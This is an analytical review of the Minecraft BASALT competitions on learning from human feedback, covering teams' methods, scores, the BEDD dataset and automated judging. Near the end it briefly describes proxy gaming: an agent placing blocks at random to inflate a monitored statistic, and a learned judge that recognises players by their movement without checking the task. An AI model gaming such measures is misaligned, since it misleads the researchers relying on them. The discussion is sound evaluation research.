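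Training minimises −log P for the clip the judge chose. If the judge picks the first clip, the loss is 0.20 and the network changes only slightly. If the judge picks the second, perhaps because the first fence has a gap in it, the loss is 1.70, and training lowers the predicted rewards in the first clip and raises those in the second. If enough judges object to gaps, the network should gradually learn to give them a low reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train an agent on the predicted rewards.

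The formula is still widely used. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the basis of the standard reward model, and *RENEW* (2026) uses it to correct errors in learned world models.

NotYourRL mostly followed *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which combined reward models with DQfD. The paper's agent first imitates demonstrations, then alternates between practising on the predicted rewards and collecting new comparisons of its own play. This did better than imitation alone in seven of nine Atari games.

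Asking people for thousands of comparisons takes time, and NotYourRL had too little of it. It therefore generated all the preferences automatically with three rules:

- a clip of a human player is better than a clip of the agent;
- a clip of the agent is better than a clip of random actions;
- a clip from later in an episode is better than one from earlier.

The last rule assumes that players get closer to the goal as an episode goes on. Shah and colleagues report that the trained reward model predicted the preferred clip with an accuracy of over 80 per cent in all four tasks, but training the agent on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent's behaviour. The team left this stage out and submitted the network it had trained by imitation. The organisers still gave NotYourRL the prize for the most creative research.

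NotYourRL's third-place agent therefore learned only by imitation, like the cloning baseline, but scored 0.76 points higher. The two used different losses, and NotYourRL also shortened the list of actions by merging similar camera movements and removing sneaking, sprinting and contradictory key combinations. As in the Diamond competitions, such choices may have mattered as much as the learning algorithm.

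### Why accurate predictions did not help

The team's result is less puzzling than it looks. Guessing would already give an accuracy of 50 per cent, and some of the pairs were probably very easy, so 80 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. An untrained or poorly trained agent jerks its camera about, walks into walls and gets stuck in water. A network can distinguish that from human play without having learned anything about caves or animal pens. If the three rules had produced equal numbers of pairs, a model that got 96 per cent right for each of the first two rules and did no better than chance on the third would still have an overall accuracy of just over 80 per cent. Shah and colleagues do not break the accuracy down by rule, so the published results do not show whether this happened.

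Even perfect predictions of the labels would have been of limited use, because an agent needs feedback on which of its own attempts was better to improve by practice. Of the three rules, only the last can compare two clips of the same agent, and it compares them by time. A clip of the agent closing the gate behind two sheep gets the same label as a clip of it wandering past an empty pen if both come from the end of an episode. The other two rules encourage the agent to resemble a human player and not to act at random, which it had already learned from imitation.

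The labels could also be wrong. In some of the organisers' demonstrations, the player did not complete the task, but the first rule still ranks every human clip above every agent clip. For example, a clip of a player looking for a suitable spot would rank above a clip of an agent that had just finished a good pen.

The earlier Atari work does not show that automatic labels can replace human judgments. Ibarz and colleagues also generated labels automatically, by marking demonstrations as better than the agent's early attempts, but they added at most 1,000 of these to 6,800 other comparisons. The extra labels helped in three games that are hard to explore but hurt in Breakout, where the human players had missed the best strategy. Most of the other comparisons came from a program that used the game's score to tell the agent's good attempts from its bad ones, and BASALT has no such score.

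Alternatively, the labels may have been adequate and the practice may have failed. Ibarz and colleagues list several reasons why training on a reward model can go wrong. The model may not fit the labels, the agent may not learn to earn the predicted reward, or the labels may contain mistakes or express the wrong goal. The accuracy figure makes only the first of these less likely. If the agent's predicted reward had risen while its behaviour stayed the same, the labels would be the likely cause. If the predicted reward had stayed flat, the cause would more likely be the learning algorithm or the four-day limit on computing. The retrospective does not report whether the predicted reward rose.

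Shah and colleagues suggest that real human judgments would most likely have made the reward model more useful, which is reasonable, but NotYourRL did not test this. *DIP-RL* (2023) also infers preferences from demonstrations, and reports that the resulting reward can guide an agent to chop trees in Minecraft, with results competitive with its baselines. Chopping trees is much simpler than any of BASALT's four tasks, except perhaps finding a cave, so automatic preferences may be good enough for some tasks but not others.

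### Few participants and little progress on the house

BASALT attracted about 300 registrations and 271 submissions, while that year's Diamond competition had about 450 registrations and 1,190 submissions. Only about five teams used a method of their own, and the others modified or extended the organisers' cloning program.

Shah and colleagues suspect several causes. The submission system was hard to use, partly because every team needed four agents. Without a reward, teams could not easily tell whether a change had helped, and even the cave task was hard enough to slow them down. Lack of money was probably a smaller obstacle, since the organisers gave 26 of 27 applicants a $500 computing grant.

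The public leaderboard was little help to teams. On AIcrowd's list of entries for the house, for example, PA-P was rated 27.9 and mina 24.6, but in the final evaluation mina scored highest on the house and PA-P came last overall. The public ratings were uncertain by about 2.7 points, roughly four times as much as the final ones, so PA-P's lead of 3.3 points meant little. Reducing the uncertainty to the final level would have taken about fifteen times as many comparisons. Some of the volunteers who judged the videos were also competitors. AIcrowd's *Problem Statements* lists a member of Obsidian and a member of NotYourRL among the five winners of the lottery for judges.

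Mina's first place on the house is not evidence of a better agent either, because the final scores there were too close to separate the teams. In the comparison by Goecks and colleagues, the human recordings scored 13 points higher than the best agent on the house, about 8 points higher on the cave and about 7 higher on the animal pen.

The rules allowed ten hours of live human feedback during training, but none of the top three teams used any. Their agents learned from data collected from people in advance. KAIROS used recordings and labelled images, and the other two teams submitted agents trained only on recordings. The competition therefore produced no successful example of an agent that improved because people had judged its own attempts.

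## The 2022 BASALT competition: fine-tuning a model that already plays

For the second BASALT competition, the organisers gave every team OpenAI's VPT models, which had already learned to play Minecraft from online video. They hoped that teams would fine-tune the models with human feedback. The winning team, GoUp, scored 0.73, but it used VPT mainly for walking and relied on object detectors and handwritten scripts for the rest. Two teams tried to learn from human preferences, and both finished slightly below the organisers' behavioural cloning baseline. Every agent scored far below the two human players.

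### What the teams received

Milani and colleagues report over 600 hours of new demonstrations, but the organisers' later count in *BEDD* is 361 hours, which matches the dataset's 26 million frames at 20 frames per second. Even by the lower count, teams had far more data than in 2021, when each task had 40 to 80 recordings. In 2022 they had 778 recordings of people building a house and 5,466 of people looking for a cave. The images were also sharper, at 640 by 360 pixels instead of 64 by 64.

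The organisers' example program fine-tuned a VPT model on these recordings by behavioural cloning, and the resulting agent served as the baseline. Under the rules in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022*, teams could still use scripts and computer vision, and the limits on computing and live human feedback stayed the same. VPT did not count towards each team's 30 MB upload limit. Teams could add other public models that had not been trained on Minecraft.

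The organisers also replaced the public voting that had misled teams in 2021. During the contest, they watched one recording of each agent and graded it from 1 to 5, where 2 meant equal to the baseline and 5 meant human level. Their grades were probably more consistent than volunteers' votes, but one recording is a very small sample.

Participation rose from 37 teams and 271 submissions in 2021 to 63 teams and 504 submissions in 2022. Milani and colleagues report that 11 teams beat the baselines, up from 10 the year before, and conclude that the newcomers were mostly less experienced. Only eight teams scored higher than the cloning baseline in the final ranking, so the count of 11 presumably comes from an earlier stage.

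### The results

Paid judges compared videos of the agents, and the organisers converted the results into TrueSkill scores in which 0 is the average player.

| Player | Average | Waterfall | Cave | House | Animal pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.42 | 2.52 | 2.34 | 2.46 |
| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 1.21 | 0.31 | 1.11 | 0.28 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | −0.10 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
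| voggite | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.21 | −0.18 | −0.20 |
| JustATry | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| TheRealMiners | −0.16 | −0.03 | 0.07 | −0.38 | −0.28 |
| yamato.kataoka | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.33 | −0.18 | −0.27 |
| corianas | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.05 | −0.24 | −0.45 |
| Li_and_Ivan | −0.31 | −0.72 | −0.15 | −0.22 | −0.14 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.43 | −0.42 | −0.19 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.32 | −0.35 | −0.36 | −0.41 |
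| Miner007 | −0.37 | −0.76 | −0.07 | −0.52 | −0.12 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.23 | −0.57 | −0.31 | −0.41 |
| Random actions | −1.35 | −1.29 | −1.80 | −1.16 | −1.14 |

The organisers' report gives GoUp's overall score as 2.09 in the text but 0.73 in the table. The 2.09 is probably a mistake, because GoUp's four task scores average 0.73 and add up to 2.91. The organisers repeat the 0.73 in *BEDD*.

GoUp's score lies about 40 per cent of the way from the cloning baseline to the average of the two humans. The ratings reflect only whose videos the judges preferred, so this doesn't mean that its agent completed 40 per cent of the tasks. The humans were also a demanding comparison because both had co-written *BEDD* and knew exactly what the instructions asked for, unlike some of the players whose waterfalls had lost to KAIROS's agent in that team's own test in 2021. AIcrowd had offered $100,000 for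 any agent that judges preferred to human players at least half the time on three of the four tasks, but no agent came close.

The scores below third place are hard to tell apart. Eight of the eleven teams finished within 0.17 points of the baseline, and the 0.07-point gap between UniTeam and voggite is probably also too small to mean much.

Milani and colleagues observe that all the agents could find their way around but differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. The scores support this. The baseline's lead over random actions was largest for the cave (1.37 points), which takes little besides walking, and smallest for the house (0.74). GoUp's lead over the next-best team was largest for the house (1.07), and it came second for the cave. Overall, the baseline, an ordinary clone built on VPT, was about as far ahead of random actions as GoUp, with all its added engineering,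 was ahead of the baseline.

### GoUp: scripts, detectors and a borrowed walk

GoUp came from NetEase, the company whose team WinOrGoHome had won the intro track of the 2021 Diamond competition. Its members noticed that in all four tasks the agent walks around looking for a target, such as a cave or flat ground, and then does something there. They wrote scripts for the parts they could describe in code and used learning for the rest.

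The agent for the animal pen has four components:

- a VPT model, fine-tuned on the cave recordings, that moves the agent around;
- a detector that finds animals in the image and identifies their species;
- a classifier that recognises flat ground where a fence could go;
- a state machine that determines which of the others is in control.

The species matters because the pen may hold only one kind of animal, and because different animals follow different food. For example, an agent that has found two chickens needs to hold seeds.

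Flat ground is harder to judge from a picture, so when GoUp's classifier labels an area as flat, a script makes the agent carry out a few actions and compares the images from before and after. If the ground is uneven, the agent digs or places blocks to level it. If that fails, it looks elsewhere.

GoUp labelled images from the recordings to train its networks: 10,000 for caves and holes, 4,000 for animals, 10,000 for flat ground and 1,750 for mountain tops. The total was less than a third of what KAIROS had labelled in 2021 for an agent that did well only on the waterfall. VPT made GoUp's agent walk better, the images were sharper, and its detector located animals within the image, whereas KAIROS's network only labelled the image as a whole. GoUp did not test these advantages separately, so it's unclear which mattered most.

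Nobody had made progress on the house-building task in 2021. GoUp wrote fixed sequences of actions for building pillars, walls and doors, and its program used the image to work out which stage the agent had reached. These sequences only work if the agent is facing exactly the right way. If it is turned by 10 degrees, a block placed four metres away ends up 0.7 metres off, which can put it in the wrong grid cell. GoUp therefore corrected the agent's orientation using the Hough transform, a standard technique for finding straight lines in an image, which works well in a world made of cubes. The instructions also asked for the house to match the style of the village, but the published description does not mention any step for this.

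The judges also answered more detailed questions about each pair of videos, and the organisers analysed these answers in *BEDD*. GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as reliably as the humans, but it chose poor locations for them and took poor pictures. In the cave task, it was reasonably good at reaching likely cave locations but struggled to find a cave. The organisers suggest that the cave detector was the bottleneck, even though caves and holes had as many labelled images as any other target.

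### UniTeam: copying the most similar moment

UniTeam, with members from Finland, Germany and India, trained nothing at all. Its agent searches the recordings for a moment that resembles its own situation and copies what the player did next. Malato, Leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Video PreTraining Latent Space*, describe the procedure:

1. Before the agent plays, VPT converts each moment in a set of recordings into a list of 1,024 numbers. The list summarises the current image together with what came shortly before it, because VPT keeps a memory of earlier frames.
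2. During play, VPT converts the agent's own situation in the same way.
3. The program finds the recorded moment whose list is closest. It measures closeness by the L1 distance, which adds up the differences between corresponding numbers. The lists (0.2, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.3), for instance, are 0.3 apart.
4. The agent performs the player's action from that moment, then the next action in the recording, and so on. After each step, the program measures the distance between the agent's new situation and the player's.
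5. When the distance exceeds 0.35, or when the agent has followed the same recording for 128 steps (6.4 seconds), the program searches again.

If the recorded player walked straight across a meadow but a tree blocks the agent, the player's view keeps changing while the agent's stays the same, so the distance soon passes 0.35. The program then looks for another moment, perhaps one when a player walked around a tree. An ordinary clone has no comparable way to detect that it has strayed from what the players did.

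The agent also stands still for the first second of each episode, because VPT's memory starts empty and the first few lists would be uninformative.

Malato and colleagues report that, in the cave task, the average distance fell from 0.37 to 0.17 when divergence triggered a search, and from 0.23 to 0.15 when the time limit triggered one. Searching for the nearest moment almost always reduces the distance, so these figures show that the recordings contained similar-looking moments, but not that the copied actions were right. The method assumes that the players always acted optimally, which is roughly true of this dataset, in which players ended 95 per cent of the episodes themselves instead of dying or running out of time.

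UniTeam led the ranking after the first round and finished second. Its agent was the best at finding caves but about average at everything else. One likely reason is that the agent never copied a recording for more than 6.4 seconds at a time. At the players' average pace, building a house would mean joining at least 60 fragments, possibly each from a different house. VPT's memory covers only seconds, so the agent also has little information about which walls already exist behind it.

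The team later tested the method more carefully on the task of finding caves. In *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset*, Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) gave every method the same 100 recordings and tested it in three runs of 200 episodes. The search agent found a cave 40 per cent of the time, compared with 15, 25 and 30 per cent for three fine-tuned VPT models, from smallest to largest. The fine-tuned agents often began by chopping down trees, a habit the researchers attribute to VPT's earlier training.

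The test was somewhat favourable to searching. One hundred recordings are less than 2 per cent of those available for the task, and the researchers expect that fine-tuning on all of them would have produced a better clone. They also removed the action that ends an episode and counted five seconds inside a cave as success, so agents did not have to recognise when they had finished, as the official task required. Still, the test shows that searching can work well with little data. *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024) continued the approach.

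### voggite: giving rare actions more weight

The third-placed team, voggite, adapted the baseline's method to use less computation. VPT is so large that fine-tuning it is slow, so the team ran all the recordings through it once, stored the resulting lists of numbers, and trained a small network to predict the player's action from them. This let the team test new ideas quickly.

One of the team's ideas was to give rare actions more weight in training. An average waterfall recording lasts 84 seconds, or 1,680 frames, and the player empties the bucket in very few of them. The organisers' report contains no formula for the weighting, but in general, if players in a certain situation take action a with probability p(a), and its weight is w(a), the clone learns probabilities proportional to w(a) · p(a).

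For example, suppose that players at the edge of a cliff pour water in 1 per cent of frames and do something else in the other 99 per cent. With equal weights, the clone learns to pour 1 per cent of the time. If pouring counts 100 times as much, its weighted share is 0.01 × 100 = 1.00, against 0.99 for everything else, so the clone pours about half the time. It will use its bucket, but it may do so before it has reached a good spot.

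The team also noticed that some actions mark a change in what the player is trying to do. For instance, a player climbs down to take the picture after emptying the bucket. The team wrote rules that changed the probabilities of other actions after these actions, such as making the agent less likely to walk forward once it had started to build. The rules gave the agent a little of the structure that GoUp put into its state machine. The waterfall was voggite's best task, and only GoUp did better on it.

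The organisers later used a similar design in the example program for *BEDD*. The program learns to imitate the players from VPT's stored output. Although the purpose of the competition was to fine-tune VPT, the organisers note in *BEDD* that the model's size makes it difficult to fine-tune on new tasks.

### KAIROS and KABasalt: learning from preferences

KAIROS won in 2021 with a handwritten plan. In 2022, several of its members instead built an agent that learns from human judgments of its own attempts, which is what the organisers had been asking for.

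In each cycle of their method, preference-based IQ-Learn (PIQL), the agent plays, people compare videos of its attempts, and a reward model attached to VPT learns to predict which videos they prefer. The agent then trains on both the predicted rewards and the demonstrations.

The Q-network is trained on both at once. IQ-Learn raises the implied reward, Q(s, a) − γV(s′), for what the players did, while ordinary reinforcement learning moves the same quantity towards the reward model's prediction. Suppose the implied reward for walking past a good building site is 0.5, because players often walked on to find a better one, but the reward model predicts −0.3, because people disliked videos of the agent wandering. IQ-Learn then raises the implied reward while reinforcement learning lowers it, and the result depends on how heavily the team weights each. PIQL also penalises the agent for departing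 from the demonstrations and for changing too much in a single update.

KABasalt, a team from Karlsruhe, planned to train an agent by imitation and then improve it with a reward model based on preferences. Milani and colleagues describe the team's main contribution as software that connects VPT to two widely used libraries, one for imitation learning and one for reinforcement learning, which had incompatible interfaces. They say KABasalt was still developing its solution after the competition, and it is unclear whether human preferences influenced the agent it submitted.

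Neither entry differed noticeably from the cloning baseline. KAIROS averaged 0.04 points less than the baseline, doing slightly better on the cave and the house and worse on the other two tasks. These scores don't show whether the preferences helped, because the organisers' report includes no version of PIQL without them. The report also doesn't give the amount of feedback either team collected.

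The only firm figure is the ten-hour limit for all four tasks. If people had compared whole attempts at the official judges' pace of about five minutes per comparison, they would have made about 117 comparisons in ten hours, or 29 per task. If they had compared short clips at the pace of the 2017 backflip experiment, they would have made over 2,000 per task. But BASALT's tasks take minutes, so a clip of a second or two would often not show whether the agent was making progress.

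Members of KAIROS discuss this problem in *DIP-RL*, their paper from the following year. A comparison gives only one bit of information, and early in training people often have to choose between two bad attempts. If neither agent places a fence post, the judge's choice gives no information about how to build a pen. *DIP-RL* also criticises the baseline's list of actions, which has 8,641 button combinations and 121 camera movements, or over a million combinations of the two. The team found this too many to learn from their own data, and most were irrelevant to the task. These remarks concern their later experiments, but PIQL built on VPT, so it probably faced the same difficulty.

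The organisers give no technical explanation for either result. They present KAIROS as a team that followed the intent of the competition and scored lower as a result. They recommend that future contests provide more varied example programs, so that teams with more ambitious approaches have working code to start from. Their five advisers each awarded a $1,000 research prize. UniTeam and KABasalt received two each, KAIROS received one, and GoUp received none.

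*DIP-RL* used a much easier version of the problem. The agent had four buttons, always started in the same place in the same world, and had to collect up to four logs. *DIP-RL* also replaced people's comparisons of videos with NotYourRL's automatic rule, which always ranks a human clip above an agent clip.

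## What BASALT has shown as a test of learning from human feedback

The organisers wanted other researchers to be able to use BASALT's four tasks after the contests ended. In 2023 they released the recordings and human judgments from the second competition as the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset, described in *BEDD*. The judgments clearly show how far the agents fell short of human players. A high score is much more doubtful evidence that an agent learned well from people, since both winning teams relied heavily on scripts.

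### Recordings and judgments

The dataset contains 13,128 attempts at the tasks by human players. An attempt counts as successful if the player ended it deliberately, which is only a rough guide to quality. One cave search counts as a success even though it ended after less than two seconds, probably because of a misclick. In 67 recordings, another player found a cave but kept exploring, and an agent trained to imitate those recordings may learn to leave a cave after finding it.

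The 3,049 comparisons cover 17 players. Besides choosing a winner and explaining the choice in at least 100 characters, judges answered more detailed questions.

| Task | Questions about each player | Questions comparing the two |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Did it find and enter a cave? | Which was better at searching, noticing caves and recognising that it was inside one? |
| MakeWaterfall | Did it make a waterfall? Was it looking at the waterfall at the end? | Which chose the better location and took the better picture? |
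| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Did it harm the village? Was the pen closed, next to a house and fitted with a gate? Did it hold two animals of one kind, and no other kind? | Which chose the better location, and which was better at finding and penning animals? |
| BuildVillageHouse | Did it harm the village? | Which house had the better location, blocks, style and looks? |

For every task, judges also chose the more human-like player. Together with the overall verdicts, this gives 27,905 answers. A program with full access to the simulator could answer most of the questions about the pen, but hardly any of those about the house.

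The organisers analysed the judges' answers about six players: the two humans, GoUp, UniTeam, the baseline and the random agent. None of the programs did better than the humans on any question. The organisers recommend using the random agent to check the judges, since it should do badly on everything except avoiding harm. An agent can avoid harm by doing nothing, so the answer to a single question would make a poor reward.

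The judges' written explanations show why some players won their matches. One judge preferred a player that had failed to make a waterfall because it at least "seemed to know how to navigate and move around". Among weak agents, a higher rating may therefore reflect general competence more than success at the task.

The organisers also used software to classify the tone of the explanations. In comparisons that involved a human expert, 92 per cent were positive, compared with 65 per cent for the baseline and 63 per cent for the random agent. The difference between the baseline and the random agent was not statistically significant, although their ratings were a full point apart, so the tone of an explanation seems to be a poor substitute for the verdict.

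It is unclear how closely the judges watched the videos. They spent an average of 375 seconds (just over 6 minutes) on each house comparison, but an agent that used all its time produced a 12-minute video. Unless the videos ran faster than the game, judges must have skipped parts of the longer ones.

### Scoring a new agent against the old ones

A researcher with a new agent can run it in the official test worlds, 11 for each task, and have people compare its videos with the stored videos of the 17 earlier players. The earlier comparisons remain valid, so judges only have to assess the new agent's matches. The organisers supply the software for this. They ask researchers to leave the simulator unchanged, give the agent only the screen image, and use human judges for the final result.

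The 2022 judging cost $14,849, or about $4.87 per usable comparison. Each player took part in about 360 comparisons on average, so testing one new agent equally thoroughly would cost about $1,750 and take 32 hours of judging. The test could cost less, because the organisers based pay on 15 minutes per answer and judges needed only about five.

The organisers compare TrueSkill with Elo and with separate assessments of each agent. TrueSkill tracks uncertainty. It can also handle matches among more than two players, which might save money, although BASALT's judges saw only two agents at a time.

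Their case against separate assessments is weaker. They object that these assessments lack an uncertainty estimate, but researchers can calculate a margin of error for a success rate or an average mark. Separate assessments also keep their meaning when the set of entrants changes, unlike BASALT's final scores. The judges' yes-or-no answers already provide some of this information, so researchers could report success rates alongside the ratings.

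### Does a high score show learning from people?

Besides the winners' scripts, other results count against BASALT as a test of learning from human feedback. None of the top three teams in 2021 used live feedback, and the two teams that pursued preference learning in 2022 finished slightly below the baseline. The prizes also rewarded rank more than method. Milani and colleagues report $14,000 for the top three places and $5,000 for research.

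In BASALT's defence, KAIROS and GoUp did learn from human feedback under the organisers' broad definition, since both trained on images that people had labelled. Shah and colleagues also say that any method of solving the tasks counts as progress.

Both points are reasonable, but they support a weaker claim. Under the broad definition, nearly every serious entry, including the baseline, learned from human feedback, so such learning cannot explain why one entry beat another. GoUp's script for building walls contains its programmers' idea of a house and would be useless for most other tasks. Its success is progress on building houses in Minecraft, but it provides little evidence about the general methods the organisers hoped to apply elsewhere.

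Milani and colleagues acknowledge that a team can usually rank high in such a contest without following its intent. The Diamond competitions addressed this with strict rules that took a lot of work to enforce. BASALT offered research prizes instead. The advisers read a description of each method, watched its agent play, and could choose whether to look at its score. This rewarded the intended methods, but only because people assessed the methods directly. KABasalt and the 2022 KAIROS entry would not have stood out by score.

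BASALT is more informative when the competing methods learn from the same information. UniTeam and the baseline both used VPT and the organisers' recordings, and neither had a script for the task. UniTeam's lead of 0.45 points is therefore some evidence about how to use demonstrations. Neither contest included a similar test of preference learning, in which several methods would learn from the same human comparisons.

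### Why preferences helped so little

The results of KAIROS and KABasalt could be due to the method, the limits on feedback and computing, or unfinished engineering. Unfinished engineering is the best-supported explanation for KABasalt, which was still developing its solution after the contest, so its score is very weak evidence about how well learning from preferences works. Milani and colleagues do not report this problem for KAIROS.

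Later work makes it unlikely that preference learning is simply unsuitable for Minecraft. *Preference Goal Tuning* (Zhao, Lian and colleagues, 2024) improved two existing agents, GROOT and STEVE-1, which follow instructions given as video or text. These agents convert an instruction into a list of numbers, called the goal, which guides their behaviour. The researchers adjusted only the goal, not the agent's network.

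In each round, the agent makes about a hundred attempts at a task. People label them as good or bad, or a program picks the attempts with the highest and lowest reward. Training then minimises

L = −log σ(β · Δ),

Δ = [log P(w) − log P₀(w)] − [log P(l) − log P₀(l)],

where w is the better attempt and l the worse one. P is the probability of the agent's actions in an attempt under the adjusted goal, and P₀ the probability under the original goal. The function σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β sets the strength of the preference. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with changes in probability in place of predicted rewards, so the method needs no reward model.

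At the start the two goals are the same, so Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If a new goal raises the logarithm for the better attempt by 3 and lowers it for the worse one by 2, Δ becomes 5, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.47.

Across 17 short tasks, the average relative improvement was 72.0 per cent for GROOT and 81.6 per cent for STEVE-1. These averages overstate the typical gain. GROOT's median improvement was 34 per cent, but on one task its success rate rose from 1.2 to 7.4 per cent, a relative improvement of 517 per cent.

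The comparisons contributed something that imitation could not. On four tasks, Zhao and colleagues also tried adjusting the goal by cloning only the agent's better attempts. This helped on one task and hurt on three, whereas learning from pairs of better and worse attempts helped on all four. But for tasks with a reward, the labels came from that reward rather than from people, so the experiment is stronger evidence that an agent can learn from accurate preferences than that people can supply them for a task like building a house.

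The method also requires the original agent to succeed occasionally. STEVE-1 never succeeded at two of the tasks, before or after the adjustment. This requirement was probably a serious problem in BASALT. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents completed the tasks in the 11 official test worlds. KAIROS's 2022 agent and a clone built on VPT each found a cave in three worlds and never completed any of the other tasks.

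So for three of the four tasks, people would mostly have been comparing one failure with another. Members of KAIROS later described this problem themselves. The weakness of the starting model may have mattered more than how KAIROS used preferences. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on the 2022 contest, reports that the VPT clone's memory of past play was too short for it to carry out long plans. Training on preferences alone would not have lengthened that memory.

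The cave task is the exception because the clone succeeded there about a quarter of the time, so people could have preferred its successes to its failures. KAIROS scored 0.08 points above the baseline on that task, which is too little to distinguish from chance. This result is stronger evidence against the method than the other three results, although too little feedback could also explain it.

The limits on feedback were tight. Zhao and colleagues tested their agents for at most 200 steps, or ten seconds, so a person could watch a hundred attempts in 17 minutes. Watching a hundred full-length attempts at each of BASALT's four tasks would take about 42 hours in total, but the rules allowed only ten hours of feedback across all four. Computing was also limited, because retraining used an old graphics processor, the same one as in the Diamond research track. It is therefore plausible that the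 agents had too little feedback or computing, but there is no direct evidence of this. Getting that evidence would require training KAIROS's agent with different amounts of feedback and checking whether it improved.

### Later use of the tasks

Researchers appear to have made little use of BASALT since 2023, probably in part because human judging is expensive. Zhao and colleagues took their tasks from another collection, SkillForge. *MineEvolve* (2026) measures how often agents obtain particular items in 70 tasks from the MCU benchmark, and *PLAICraft* (2025) mentions BASALT and BEDD only as earlier work.

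The main recent exception is by Ryu and colleagues, who tested an agent called Mirror on all four tasks. Mirror's planner generates a short video of what should happen next, and a second network infers the actions needed to make it happen. The planner learned from about 2,900 hours of human play and then from BASALT's recordings, without seeing which keys the players pressed.

The second network learns the controls by playing. It guesses an action, adds some random variation, and learns from what happens. If the planned video shows the view turning left but the agent turns right, the network learns which action turns the view right, so even a failed attempt gives it a correct example. The planner starts again from whatever situation the agent has reached, so the agent can keep trying. This stage took five hours of play, or 360,000 frames, for each BASALT task.

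| Success rate | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Mirror, without recorded actions | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, with recorded actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp, 2022 | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| UniTeam, 2022 | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS, 2022 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clone built on VPT | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

According to Ryu and colleagues, Mirror is the first agent to complete the waterfall task through learned behaviour alone. Four newer agents that follow instructions, including GROOT and STEVE-1, found caves in 36 to 45 per cent of the worlds and completed none of the other tasks. But each task was tested in only 11 worlds, and Mirror found caves in just two more of them than UniTeam. Ryu and colleagues also claim in their abstract that Mirror outperforms methods with hand-engineered knowledge of the tasks,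 but this is true only for the cave. GoUp matched the version of Mirror without recorded actions on the waterfall, did better on the pen and the house, and had a higher average over the four tasks.

Ryu and colleagues used their own criteria instead of human comparisons. A waterfall counted if the agent had placed the water and the waterfall was in view at the end, whether or not it was beautiful. For Mirror, running out of time also counted as taking the picture. Success rates can hide differences in quality. GoUp's success rate for houses was 91 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for humans, but the judges in 2022 had rated GoUp about 1.2 points below the human experts on that task.

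Mirror learned from human videos and its own practice, without anyone judging its attempts. It is therefore further evidence that demonstrations are useful, but it does not show what human preferences could add.

The same method also improved results on the diamond task, using a handwritten program to choose the next item to obtain. The version trained on recorded actions obtained diamonds in 5.5 per cent of hour-long episodes, compared with 0.7 per cent for Dreamer 4. A version that learned the controls during about ten million frames of play, slightly more than MineRL's limit, made iron pickaxes in 15.6 per cent of episodes but obtained no diamonds.

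### Automated judges

A program that could compare two videos as people do would remove much of the cost of using BASALT. In *BEDD*, the organisers propose using such programs for quick checks during development, but want people to keep making the final assessment. They also suggest monitoring training with simple statistics, such as how often an agent presses the movement keys or the block-placing button. They warn against using these statistics as training targets, since an agent could place blocks at random to raise the count.

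Vision-language models, which take in images or video along with text, are an obvious candidate for judging agents automatically. *MineStudio* (2024), a software toolkit for Minecraft agents, includes an evaluation tool that uses them to analyse videos of an agent's attempts. Using such a model for BASALT would first require evidence that its assessments agree with those of human judges.

BEDD's 3,049 comparisons could provide that test, but simple agreement with the human verdicts would be a misleading measure. About 37 per cent of the verdicts were draws, so a program that always answered "draw" would agree that often. A program trained on some of the comparisons could also learn to recognise the human experts and the random agent by how they move, and then predict many verdicts without checking whether anyone had built a pen. NotYourRL's reward model may have had the same weakness. A better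 test would use agents that the program had not seen in training and include pairs in which the same agent succeeds in one video and fails in the other. People would have to judge these same-agent pairs, because BEDD compares only different players.
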